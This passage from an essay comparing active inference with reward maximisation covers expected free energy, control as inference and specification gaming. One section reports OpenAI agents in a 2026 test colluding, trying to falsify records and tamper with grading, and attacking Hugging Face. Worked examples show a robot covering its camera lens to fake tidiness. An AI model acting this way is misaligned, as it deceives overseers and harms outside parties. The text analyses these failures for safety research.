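Variational free energy has a clear justification because it is an upper bound on surprisal, and advocates have often presented G as the same quantity applied to the future. As Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the argument, an agent must minimise its free energy, so it must choose actions that will minimise its free energy later. Since it does not know what it will observe, it minimises the expected value of that future free energy.

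Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) gives a more formal version. It derives as a corollary that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's future state. It also presents risk as expected complexity and ambiguity as expected inaccuracy, so G resembles the complexity-minus-accuracy form of F.

Millidge and colleagues argue that the resemblance is misleading. Complexity, the distance the belief moves from the prior, increases F. Its average over the observations a plan might produce is exactly the information gain. In a direct extension of F into the future, which they call the *free energy of the future*, the information gain therefore has the opposite sign from the one it has in G. They conclude that this extension discourages exploration, so curiosity does not follow from minimising free energy into the future.

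In the gas example, if the designer's preferences are placed on observations, the penalty on information cancels out the improvement in accuracy that the same information brings. The free energy of the future then reduces to minus the expected log-preference, which is 1.61 nats for inspecting and 1.20 for staying. The robot stays in the corridor because this objective neither penalises nor rewards information overall. Inspecting wins only after the information gain of 0.49 nats is subtracted to obtain G.

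Because of this subtraction, G also lacks F's guarantee of never falling below the surprisal. In the example, G for the inspection is 1.12 nats, while the expected surprisal of the outcomes under the preference prior is 1.61. Lowering G does not necessarily lower that surprisal, since G can also fall because the agent expects to learn more. Friston's corollary concerns a different surprisal, in a physical system that has settled into a steady state, and does not provide the guarantee for a robot whose preferences a designer wrote down.

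Millidge and colleagues suggest starting instead from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, taken over states and observations together. This gives a score called the *free energy of the expected future*, which keeps a term for information gain, so the agent still seeks information. The agent can use the same formula for inference and for choosing plans. This is a reasonable starting point for a design, but it is new, and an engineer has to justify it on its merits.

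### When the formulations disagree

The two readings of G in the gas example agree because both place preferences on observations. Many agents instead have preferences over hidden states. A designer may care whether there is a leak rather than what the detector displays. Risk then becomes the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones, and the ambiguity term is unchanged.

Champion and colleagues tried to derive four published formulations of G from a single definition. The four are the two above, the version with risk over states, and one that rewards keeping many future states open. The researchers found no definition that was both justified and able to yield all four. They could recover all four by defining G as risk over observations plus ambiguity, but two of them only as upper bounds, and nobody has derived that definition from first principles. The definition of G as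 risk over states plus ambiguity has been derived, by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but it yields only two of the four.

The link between the versions also restricts what a designer may prefer, because the preferred observations must be the ones that the preferred states would produce through the agent's actual sensors. Champion and colleagues consider a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time and a designer who wants the first reading 80 per cent of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. Even a world that was always in the first state would produce the first reading only 60 per cent of the time. A designer whose gas detector is 95 per cent reliable likewise cannot, without contradiction, ask for a reading of "clear" 99 per cent of the time.

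Champion and colleagues stress that this is a problem with the derivations. Working agents can use either kind of preference, as long as nobody treats the two as interchangeable. They leave open whether the choice affects behaviour, but it does in the gas example. Suppose the designer now assigns 0.9 to there being no leak and still assigns 0.6 to warmth. Given how the detector works, these preferences imply a probability of 0.86 for a "clear" reading at the boiler and 0.5 for one in the corridor.

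| Plan | G with risk over states | G with risk over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the boiler | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Stay in the corridor | 1.65 | 1.20 |

The robot inspects the boiler if risk is calculated over states, but stays where it is if risk is calculated over observations. Neither plan changes the probability of a leak, so the risk over states is the same for both, and the robot chooses to inspect because that gives a clearer reading. Risk over observations penalises inspection because the detector would read "gas" with probability 0.47, while the designer's preferred probability for that reading is only 0.14. In effect, the robot avoids the boiler because it expects an unwelcome reading there. Both versions are called expected free energy, and both use the same model and preferences.

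A 2023 derivation by Friston and co-workers brings the formulations together, but only in a special case. As Champion and colleagues describe it, it applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations, whose observations reveal the state without error. Ambiguity is then zero, so the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and co-workers keep the term in applications so that the agent seeks out unambiguous situations and comes to behave like such a system. The derivation does not establish the formula for a robot with a noisy detector, which is the kind that needs to plan how to gather information.

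Champion and colleagues also clear up a confusion between preferences and predictions. Some older papers used the same symbol for the observations an agent prefers and the observations its model expects, and then applied Bayes' rule across the two. A short proof shows that if the agent's sensor model and posterior beliefs are the same with and without the preferences, the states it prefers must be identical to the states it expects. Byrnes's objection about wanting and expecting would apply fully to such an agent. Champion and colleagues avoid this by using separate distributions for predictions and preferences, as Wen's equations do.

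### Recovering the score by adding priors

Nuijten and colleagues recently took a different approach, asking what an agent would have to believe for ordinary variational free energy to produce G. They first multiply the agent's generative model of the future by a preference prior over states. When the agent's forecast agrees with its model, minimising F then ranks plans by expected log-preference alone, so the agent does not seek information for its own sake.

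They then multiply the model by three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*. The first weights each plan in proportion to the exponential of the entropy of q(s | π), so plans that leave many future states possible get more weight. This turns the expected log-preference into risk. The second gives more weight to states that produce clear observations, which adds the ambiguity term. The third favours observations from which the agent would learn about the parameters of its model, which adds novelty. With these factors, F equals the expected value of G across plans, plus a complexity term and a constant.

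When choosing a plan, the agent considers a complexity term, C, as well as G. C grows as the future that the agent forecasts under a plan departs from what its model predicts, and is zero when they agree. De Vries values this term as a safeguard against speculative plans, because the model reflects past experience. He also includes a prior over plans, which can represent habits. The probability of a plan is then proportional to exp(−G − C − P), where P is the penalty that the prior gives the plan.

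De Vries concludes that choosing plans by expected free energy "does not introduce a new principle" and follows from standard variational inference, given these modelling commitments. This is mathematically correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the commitments. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the epistemic priors to make F split into G and a complexity term, not to represent what an agent would believe beforehand. The priors also depend on the posterior. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts, but these change with the agent's beliefs, so the agent has to search for beliefs consistent with the priors they generate. In the experiments, the search converged reliably.

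The same device would work for almost any objective. If a planner can calculate some quantity K for each plan, we can add a prior over plans proportional to exp(−K). Minimising F will then make plans with a low K more probable, just as step 5 does for G. K could be minus the expected reward, or it could be the information gain, which would produce a robot that avoids learning. So minimising variational free energy restricts what a planner will do very little.

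Their experiments illustrate this by comparing three planners, all formulated as minimising variational free energy. The first had only the preference prior, the second added a correction for chance events, and the third had the epistemic priors. In a T-shaped maze where a cue shows which arm holds the reward, the planner with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. The other two never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time.

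The correction for chance events addresses a known weakness of planning by inference. Millidge and colleagues describe an active inference agent as inferring which actions it most probably took, given that it achieved its goals. Taken literally, this can make the agent too optimistic. A robot that assumes the building ended up safe may infer that the leak sealed itself, and see no need to act. The correction stops the planner from treating chance events as something it controls. It was also tested in DoorKey, a larger environment where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. The planner without the correction or the epistemic priors succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes, while the other two each succeeded in 89 per cent. The information seeker took slightly longer, averaging 30.7 steps against 27.3. Seeking information didn't help it,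 because an agent in DoorKey finds the key and the door simply by moving around.

Nuijten and colleagues describe the epistemic priors as necessary and sufficient for this kind of information gathering. Their results in the two mazes support sufficiency well, but necessity holds only among the planners they tested. In the Reactivity Maze, knowing the goal raises the attainable reward from 0.33 to 1, so a planner that planned different actions for each thing the cue might reveal would visit the cue for the reward alone.

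De Vries offers another reason to adopt the priors, based on the physics of large systems. When an agent consists of many smaller agents, their random fluctuations tend to average out, and the whole responds almost deterministically to what it senses. The agent is then uncertain only about the environment, and he concludes from this that it will seek information. The argument may describe some natural systems, but a programmer who builds a robot can still leave the priors out, as the comparison planners show.

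Perception and planning can therefore share one formula and one set of algorithms. The planners in DoorKey looked 20 steps ahead in an environment too large for the standard implementations of G and of sophisticated inference, because they could use approximations statisticians had developed for variational inference. But perception and planning use different models. To work out whether there is a leak, the robot must use a model containing its honest estimate of how often boilers leak. To decide what to do, it multiplies that model by the designer's preferences and by priors that reward curiosity. If it used this second model for perception, the preferences would distort its beliefs, as happened with the blocked robot arm. Advocates count curiosity among the safety advantages of active inference, but it comes from the designer's choice of priors in the second model, not from free energy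 minimisation as such.

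## How the objective differs from maximising reward

A designer can convert a reward function into a preference prior, or the reverse, without changing which outcomes count as better. Even so, an agent that minimises expected free energy may choose a different plan from a reward maximiser with the same goals.

### Turning rewards into preferences

Suppose a cleaning robot either leaves a room tidy or damages something in it, and the designer has written a reward R(o) for each outcome. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make the preference for each outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward:

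c(o) = exp( R(o) / T ) / Z

T is a positive number called the temperature, and Z is the constant that makes the preferences add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the outcomes that a plan might produce gives

expected log-preference = expected reward / T − ln Z

T and Z are the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest expected log-preference also has the highest expected reward. If a task has several steps, adding the rewards corresponds to multiplying the preferences.

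With a reward of 0 for a tidy room, −2.20 for damage and a temperature of 1, the preferences are 0.9 and 0.1. Halving the temperature sharpens them to 0.988 and 0.012, while doubling it flattens them to 0.75 and 0.25. A reward maximiser chooses the same plan in all three cases, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the order of the plans. An agent that minimises expected free energy might choose a different plan when the temperature changes, so its designer has to decide how sharp the preferences should be as well as how to rank the outcomes.

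The conversion also works in reverse, since T × ln c(o) is a reward function. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the common point that active inference control does not require an explicit reward function. The designer doesn't have to write one down, but assigning 0.9 to tidy and 0.1 to damage still fixes how much worse damage is. An absolute prohibition also has an equivalent, because a preference of zero corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. Either one rules out every plan with any chance of the forbidden outcome. If every plan carries some chance of it, all the plans score equally badly and the agent has no basis for choosing.

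### Planning as inference with rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own version of planning as Bayesian inference, called *control as inference*. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to the agent's model at each step, recording whether the step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward, so rewards must be zero or negative. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it took. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. If each action has only one possible outcome, the sequence with the highest reward is the most probable.

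The method can go badly wrong when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action always gives a reward of −1, and another gives 0 or −10 with equal probability. The second action is worse on average, at −5. But the probability that the step was optimal is exp(−1), or 0.37, for the safe action and 0.50, the average of exp(0) and exp(−10), for the gamble. An agent that initially considers both actions equally likely would therefore assign a probability of 0.58 to having gambled. It assumes that things turned out well, so it gives little weight to the −10 outcome. Levine warns that such an agent may take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward.

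*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to stop the agent from revising its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. The agent then weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward, and chooses the safe one with probability 0.98. Nuijten and colleagues had to correct the same kind of optimism in their planners, so it affects planning by inference in general, whether the agent is given rewards or preferences.

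The corrected method maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions. The entropy term makes the agent vary its behaviour at random, which helps it explore. When the rewards are very large, this term hardly matters and the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser.

Millidge and colleagues found that control as inference and active inference differ mainly in where the goals enter the model. Control as inference adds the optimality variable to an otherwise unbiased model of the world. Active inference, as they formulate it, changes the model itself so that it predicts preferred observations. This change produces the information gain term, which control as inference lacks. When they instead put the preferences into the part of the model that links states to observations, the information gain term disappeared, and they obtained exactly the control-as-inference objective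 for a fully observed world.

Two other works support this close relationship. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with hidden states and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) shows that several apparent differences are matters of convention. For example, active inference usually chooses whole plans and control as inference usually chooses single actions, but researchers can rewrite each in the other's form.

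Control as inference has one advantage over active inference that matters for safety, which is that it always keeps the agent's beliefs about the world separate from its goals. Designers using active inference have to choose to separate them, as in the redesigned robot arm controller.

### Matching preferences or maximising them

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides objectives into two classes. An *evidence objective* maximises expected log-preference, which is equivalent to maximising expected reward. A *divergence objective* matches the predicted outcomes to the preferred ones by minimising the KL divergence between their distributions. This divergence is the risk term of expected free energy, and minimising it is the same as maximising the sum of the expected log-preference and the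 entropy of the predicted outcomes.

An agent with a divergence objective therefore gets credit for unpredictable outcomes. Suppose the cleaning robot has preferences of 0.9 for a tidy room and 0.1 for damage, and must choose between two plans. Plan A always leaves the room tidy. Plan B damages something one time in ten. The robot sees exactly what has happened, so ambiguity is zero and expected free energy equals the divergence.

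| Plan | Expected log-preference | Entropy of outcomes | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always tidy | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| B: damage one time in ten | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

A reward maximiser chooses plan A, but plan B has the lower expected free energy because its outcomes match the preference prior exactly. The reward maximiser uses the number 0.1 as a measure of how bad damage is, whereas the free energy minimiser uses it as a target for how often damage should happen, and plan A causes damage less often than that.

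The other way of writing expected free energy gives the same result and shows where the credit comes from. Plan B creates uncertainty about whether the robot will break something, and carrying out the plan resolves it. The objective rewards this as an information gain of 0.325 nats, which exactly cancels the loss in expected log-preference.

The result changes if B's randomness comes from the sensor instead. Suppose plan B leaves the room in one known condition, but the camera reports "damage" one time in ten at random. The predicted observations still match the preferences, so the risk is zero, but the ambiguity is 0.325 nats. Expected free energy is 0.325 for B and 0.105 for A, so the robot chooses A. It avoids a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, although in the earlier case it accepted the same chance of real damage that it could see clearly. The reward maximiser chooses A in both cases.

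Millidge and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a preferred distribution that has two peaks. When they optimised an evidence objective, the predicted outcomes were concentrated in a narrow spike at the higher peak. With a divergence objective, the predictions reproduced both peaks almost perfectly. They suggest that the second result could explain *probability matching*, which psychologists have observed in people. When one option pays 90 per cent of the time and another pays 10 per cent, people often choose the worse option on about a tenth of their turns. This pays on 82 per cent of turns, whereas always choosing the better option pays on 90 per cent. Millidge and colleagues argue that the extra exploration might make up for the loss in environments that change. That may be so, but the benefit matters little if the worse option injures someone.

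They also conclude that evidence objectives in effect minimise information gain. This is misleading as a description of behaviour, because an evidence objective gives the same score to two plans that lead to equally good outcomes, however much the agent would learn from each.

A designer could make the agent favour plan A over plan B by lowering the probability that the preference prior gives to damage. Below about 0.037, A has the lower expected free energy. A would still score worse than a plan that caused damage exactly as often as the prior specifies, but the gap becomes very small as that probability falls. At 1 in 10,000, a plan that never causes damage scores only 0.0001 nats worse than one that matches the prior exactly, so almost any other difference between the two plans would determine which scores better.

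### When active inference maximises reward

Sharpening preferences is equivalent to lowering the temperature. With the original rewards of 0 and −2.20, plans A and B tie at a temperature of about 0.68, and the agent chooses A at any lower temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent's preferences concentrate entirely on the outcomes with the highest reward. Da Costa and colleagues proved that in this limit the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent prefers those that leave many future states open and produce clear observations.

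The proof assumes that the agent knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, and that its inferences about hidden states are exact. Da Costa and colleagues judge success by *Bellman optimality*, which requires that no other way of choosing actions would collect more expected reward from any situation. The standard active inference planner meets this criterion only when it plans a single step ahead. When it plans further ahead, it gives weight to plans that the agent would abandon once it saw how things had turned out.

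Sophisticated inference meets the standard for any finite number of steps because it works backwards from the last decision. In this limit it coincides with *backward induction*. For example, someone who wants to be at the grocery store works out that they must drive there, and therefore that they should put their shoes on now. In practice, sophisticated inference usually relies on approximate beliefs, so the reward it collects depends on their accuracy.

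These results show that active inference can do what an ideal reward maximiser does, which addresses the worry that it is too weak. They are less encouraging about safety, because in the same limit the agent chooses whichever plan the reward function ranks highest, even if the reward function is wrong.

### The other free energy in decision theory

Decision theorists also use the term "free energy" for something different. Gottwald and Braun describe a family of models, including one by Ortega and Braun (2013), in which an agent weighs the benefit of a good decision against the cost of working it out. The agent maximises

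expected utility − (1/β) × KL( p(a) ‖ p₀(a) )

Here p₀(a) is the agent's default distribution over actions, which it follows without deliberating, and p(a) is its distribution after deliberating. The KL divergence measures how much information processing the change requires, and the larger β is, the smaller the penalty on that processing. The best trade-off between utility and processing gives each action a probability proportional to p₀(a) × exp(β × utility).

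Suppose the cleaning robot by default works carefully with probability 0.2 and hurriedly with probability 0.8, and careful work has utility 1 and hurried work utility 0. With β at 0.1, the objective penalises thinking heavily, and the probability of careful work rises only to 0.22. It rises to 0.40 with β at 1 and to 0.97 with β at 5. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes a pure utility maximiser.

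The KL divergence in this formula compares the agent's actions with its habits, not predicted outcomes with preferred ones. Utility remains a separate quantity, and the formula has no term for information gain. This model is therefore closest to control as inference. If the habits make all actions equally likely, subtracting the divergence has the same effect as adding the entropy of the actions.

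The penalty on information processing can make an agent more cautious, because it discourages large departures from default behaviour. Gottwald and Braun note that the same mathematics also gives a rule for acting when the agent's model may be wrong. But the value of this caution depends on the default behaviour, and a robot that hurries by default will tend to keep hurrying. An argument for this kind of caution also doesn't automatically apply to active inference, because an active inference agent has no comparable penalty unless the designer supplies one, for instance through the prior over plans that de Vries uses to represent habits.

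### The proponents' case

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious case for treating active inference as more than a variant of reward maximisation. They argue that reward maximisation leaves out essential parts of intelligent behaviour, which is why engineers add curiosity bonuses, whereas expected free energy already includes exploration. They also claim that an active inference agent's decisions are explainable, because every difference in behaviour comes from a difference in the agent's model or preferences, which the user can specify. They claim that such agents are also averse to risk, which matters in work such as robot-assisted surgery. They conclude that active inference provides "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making".

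Their argument starts from physics and, like de Vries's, assumes that large systems such as people respond deterministically to their environment. From this they derive that a course of action becomes less probable as its expected free energy rises. But the agent's "preferences" here are the probabilities with which events will unfold, given its history, so anything the agent reliably brings about counts as something it prefers. This may be a reasonable way to describe an animal, but an engineer has to decide what a robot should prefer before the robot has done anything.

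Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their claims with a T-shaped maze in which an agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step spent there, and the other costs $1,000. A cue in the bottom arm shows which top arm pays. The active inference agent visits the cue and is then certain to collect $1,000. Their reward maximiser assigns every first move an average value of $0, so it moves at random, and a quarter of the time it stays in the middle and learns nothing. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain always leaves the middle, but it is equally likely to go to each top arm or to the cue.

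This comparison handicaps the reward maximiser by making it consider only the next step. If it planned both steps, visiting the cue would lead to $1,000. Trying a top arm would also lead to $1,000 on average, because it reveals where the money is and the total is either $2,000 or $0. The agent would never stay in the middle, which leads to an average of $0. It would still have no reason to prefer the cue to the gamble, so risk aversion is the only possible advantage of active inference in this maze.

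But the definition of expected free energy does not produce this risk aversion either. Da Costa and colleagues base the log-preferences on the dollar amounts, so money affects the score only through its average, which is the same for the cue and the gamble. The agent is equally uncertain beforehand about which arm is the good one, and neither option involves noisy observations. The two options therefore have the same expected free energy, whether the agent looks one step ahead or two. To make the agent prefer the certain $1,000, the designer has to make the preferences penalise losses more than they favour equal gains.

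The proponents reply that rewards produce cautious behaviour only if someone tunes them. They acknowledge that charging $1 for staying in the middle and $1,001 for the loss would make the reward maximisers behave exactly like the active inference agent. But they ask why the figure should be $1,001 and not $1,005, and warn that such choices have unexpected effects in complex environments. This is a fair criticism of reward design, but it applies equally to preferences, since the theory doesn't specify, for instance, how strongly the gas boiler robot should prefer warmth.

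They also claim that active inference is universal, since any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. If this is right, it weakens the case for safety, because a reward maximiser that harms people would have an active inference counterpart that does the same harm. Safety would then depend on which models and preferences designers choose, and on whether the framework helps them choose well.

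### What is left for a safety argument

In 2024, Millidge, who had worked on several of these comparisons, looked back on his doctoral research and judged that active inference and reinforcement learning are nearly the same and differ mainly in how they encode reward. Active inference agents that he and others built with deep neural networks produced results similar to those of deep reinforcement learning. He found the mathematics of information seeking interesting but saw no clear practical advantage over adding an exploration bonus to a reward maximiser. His judgement is based on the field as he knew it up to about 2021, so it does not cover the recent planners of Nuijten and colleagues, but the mathematical relationships it relies on have not changed.

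He was more hopeful that Bayesian ideas in general could contribute to AI safety. He thought that many of the failures people fear occur because an agent is too certain of its goals and pursues them too hard, and that a divergence objective is a natural way to describe an agent that optimises less forcefully.

For example, once the cleaning robot's chance of causing damage is down to one in ten, a robot with a divergence objective gains nothing by reducing it further. A reward maximiser still gains from every reduction, so it has a reason to take increasingly drastic measures, such as locking people out of the room. This difference comes from the objective itself, but the same property makes the robot with the divergence objective choose plan B over a plan that causes no damage at all. If the designer sharpens the preferences to prevent this, the robot becomes more like a reward maximiser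 and again has a reason to eliminate any remaining chance of damage. Whether a designer can find a useful middle ground depends on the task and on what else the preferences cover.

The built-in value of information is another real difference, but a smaller one than proponents suggest, because a far-sighted reward maximiser also gathers information it expects to use. Active inference adds a motive to gather information that the agent has no use for, or could use only beyond its planning horizon. Designers of reward-based agents can add a similar motive. For example, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents K-learning as a modification of control as inference that deals properly with the agent's uncertainty. The paper relates K-learning to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.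 Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical and practical differences between these approaches to exploration remain largely unstudied.

Active inference also requires an explicit model of the world, which makes forecasts that an engineer could inspect. Many reinforcement learning agents make no such forecasts, because they only learn which action to take in each situation. Active inference has little of this advantage over reinforcement learning agents that plan with a learned model.

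## Whether preferences avoid the failures of rewards

In a textbook example, a robot earns a reward for every gram of dust it picks up, and learns to empty its bag onto the floor and collect the same dust again. It can increase its reward without limit this way. Advocates of active inference argue that an agent with preferred outcomes has less reason to do this than one that maximises reward. For instance, a designer could specify the preferred amount of dust as a bell curve centred on 1 kilogram a day, with a standard deviation of 0.25 kilograms. A robot that recycled its dust until the day's total reached 50 kilograms would then score about 19,000 nats worse than one that stopped at 1 kilogram.

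The bell curve keeps the robot from overshooting its 1-kilogram target, but not from reaching it in a way the designer did not intend. On a day when the floor holds only 0.2 kilograms of dust, stopping there scores 5.1 nats worse than reaching 1 kilogram, so the robot would still empty its bag and collect the dust again until it reached the target. A reward maximiser whose reward was the logarithm of the same curve would also stop at 1 kilogram, and it too could get there in an unintended way.

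### Gaming a test in 2026

Recent AI agents have put great effort into reaching a target in unintended ways. In July 2026 OpenAI ran language-model agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages and within hours worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything.

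The agents expected an automated scorer to check their records for a genuine break-in, so they looked for ways to replace the target program with a weaker one, falsify the records or tamper with the grading. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check they were trying to fool.

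OpenAI trains such models with reinforcement learning, but METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so the incident does not show that rewards caused it. It does show how much effort current agents may put into satisfying a measurement instead of doing the task. Preferences over the same measurement would not remove the incentive. Suppose an active inference agent has an impossible task and a preference of 0.99 for the message "passed". Honest work is certain to fail and has an expected free energy of 4.6 nats, while a deception that is certain to work has 0.01 nats. One sample preference in Wen's proposal is for a simple solution "while satisfying all test cases", and an agent could satisfy the test cases by changing them.

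### The dark room

It seems that an agent that minimises surprisal could do well even more easily by finding a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens and staying there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation, in which Friston answers that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as on how much its sensations vary.

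Suppose an agent's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. Outdoors, where it is light 90% of the time, its average surprisal is 0.33 nats. In the dark room its sensations never vary, but each has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, so the agent leaves. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.01 nats in the same room, so it stays. For this reason, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark room problem a misapprehension.

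Thornton objects that the answer now depends entirely on the model. He imagines four robots that film football matches. All of them minimise surprisal, but they calculate probabilities differently. Each finds a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first expects the colours of solid objects under ordinary light, so it moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second judges the picture by its overall statistics, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture, and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands the world much as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

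Friston replies that, in a given environment, one of the possible robots will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But as Clark points out, someone first has to decide what job the robots are competing to do. Friston says the job is to keep free energy low over time, which he equates with continuing to exist. This may be a reasonable answer for animals, but it does not help a designer who wants football footage. A robot that expects to see a blank wall and films one could have lower free energy than a robot that follows the match.

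Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, raise a similar objection to theories of the mind. If we can explain why people leave dark rooms by saying that they predict they will not stay, we can explain any behaviour by adding a suitable prediction. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such claims are either false or trivially true. Bodily needs do not solve the problem either, because someone lying in the dark could predict growing hunger, and eventually death, with very little error, a point Sun and Firestone cite from Klein's *What do predictive coders want?*

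Defenders of the theory gave two answers. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, treat goals as predictions that an agent holds with high precision, some of them from birth. Seth, Millidge and two colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period will leave the room to learn about the world. They say this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics, but three of the four also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which concludes that it does not. Curiosity also declines as an agent learns. A cleaning robot that already knows a building well would gain little information by leaving its cupboard, even if the floors were dirty.

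Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by imagining the room fitted with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else would keep the body in its expected state. An agent that minimises surprise should stay there, but a person probably would not. Explaining the difference by saying that people optimistically predict feasts and hikes reintroduces desires under another name, because these predictions are optimistic only because people want such things. They add that people also predict outcomes they hope to prevent, such as drinking too much on a night out. If predictions drove actions, this one would make them drink more.

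These objections are less serious for robots than for a theory of the mind, because the designer supplies the desires explicitly, as a preference prior, and can keep them separate from the robot's forecasts. But telling the robot to minimise surprise does not specify a goal, so she still has to specify everything she wants. A cleaning robot that prefers a full battery, a steady temperature and no collisions can achieve all three by staying on its charging dock. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise finds that what minimises free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences.

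### Covering the lens

Suppose the robot does have a preference about tidiness, and the designer has placed it on the camera image, with 0.99 for "tidy" and 0.01 for "untidy". The room is untidy, and the robot has two plans. It can clean, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time, or it can cover the lens with a photograph of a tidy room. The camera is accurate when uncovered, so neither plan involves any ambiguity and expected free energy equals the risk:

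G(clean) = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) = 0.041

G(cover) = 1 × ln(1/0.99) = 0.010

The robot covers the lens. The designer can prevent this by placing the same preferences on the state of the room. Covering the lens leaves the room untidy, which scores ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, while cleaning still scores 0.041. A reward maximiser that receives the log-preference as its reward makes the same two choices:

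| Plan | G, preferences on image | G, preferences on room | Expected reward, based on image | Expected reward, based on room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.240 | −0.240 |
| Cover the lens | 0.010 | 4.6 | −0.010 | −4.6 |

The repair therefore works equally well for both kinds of agent, provided that they estimate the state of the room. Active inference agents always do, and so do reinforcement learners that plan with a model of hidden states. A reinforcement learner without such a model would need a person or another sensor to supply the right reward during training. However, active inference also lets designers define preferences over observations instead of states, as Wen does, and an agent with those preferences does best by covering the lens.

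The table shows one advantage for active inference. With preferences on the image, covering the lens beats cleaning by 0.230 for the reward maximiser but by only 0.031 for the free energy minimiser. The difference is the 0.199 nats of information that the free energy minimiser would get from the camera about whether its cleaning had worked. A covered lens provides no information. The free energy minimiser would clean if the designer lowered the preference for "tidy" below about 0.981. At 0.95, for example, cleaning has an expected free energy of 0 and covering the lens has 0.051. The reward maximiser covers the lens at any preference above 0.5.

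This supports the claim that matching a distribution gives an agent less reason to cheat, and here the benefit comes from the objective itself. But the protection is fragile. Suppose the robot could put a small screen in front of the lens that showed a tidy room 99 per cent of the time and an untidy one otherwise. If the robot's model treats the picture on the screen as a hidden state, this plan matches the preferences exactly and the camera reveals which picture is showing. The plan's expected free energy is 0, which is lower than that of cleaning, even though the information the robot gains is about its own fake pictures.

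With preferences over the room, the robot's choice also depends on its model of the lens. If the robot assigns a probability above 0.95 to the room being tidy after it covers the lens, it will again choose to cover the lens. A designer who writes the model by hand can include a covered lens as a separate state, but a robot that learns its model from ordinary footage may never have seen a covered lens. A model in which the image always reveals the room would then fit the footage as well as one in which the lens can be covered, so Bayes' rule would leave the robot's relative confidence in the two models unchanged.

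### Evidence from language models

No one has tested these arguments on active inference agents at the scale of modern language models, but the tuning of language models provides a related test. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its texts receive high rewards. If they only maximised reward, the best possible result would be a model that always produced the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. The usual method also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, which is the language model before this tuning. This is the same trade-off that Ortega and Braun describe between utility and information processing, with the reward as the utility and the base model as the default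 behaviour. The best solution therefore has the same form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp( r(x) / λ ) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a text x, r(x) is the reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence of the tuned model from the target distribution π*. Korbak and colleagues relate this to active inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result for agents that take many steps, with a sequence of states in place of the text. The proof holds for any reward function, including a wrong one.

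To see what the penalty does when the reward is wrong, suppose 1 per cent of the base model's answers are good, with both a reward and a true value of 2. Another 0.1 per cent exploit an error in the reward model and receive a reward of 6, but have a true value of 0. All other answers have a reward and a true value of 0.

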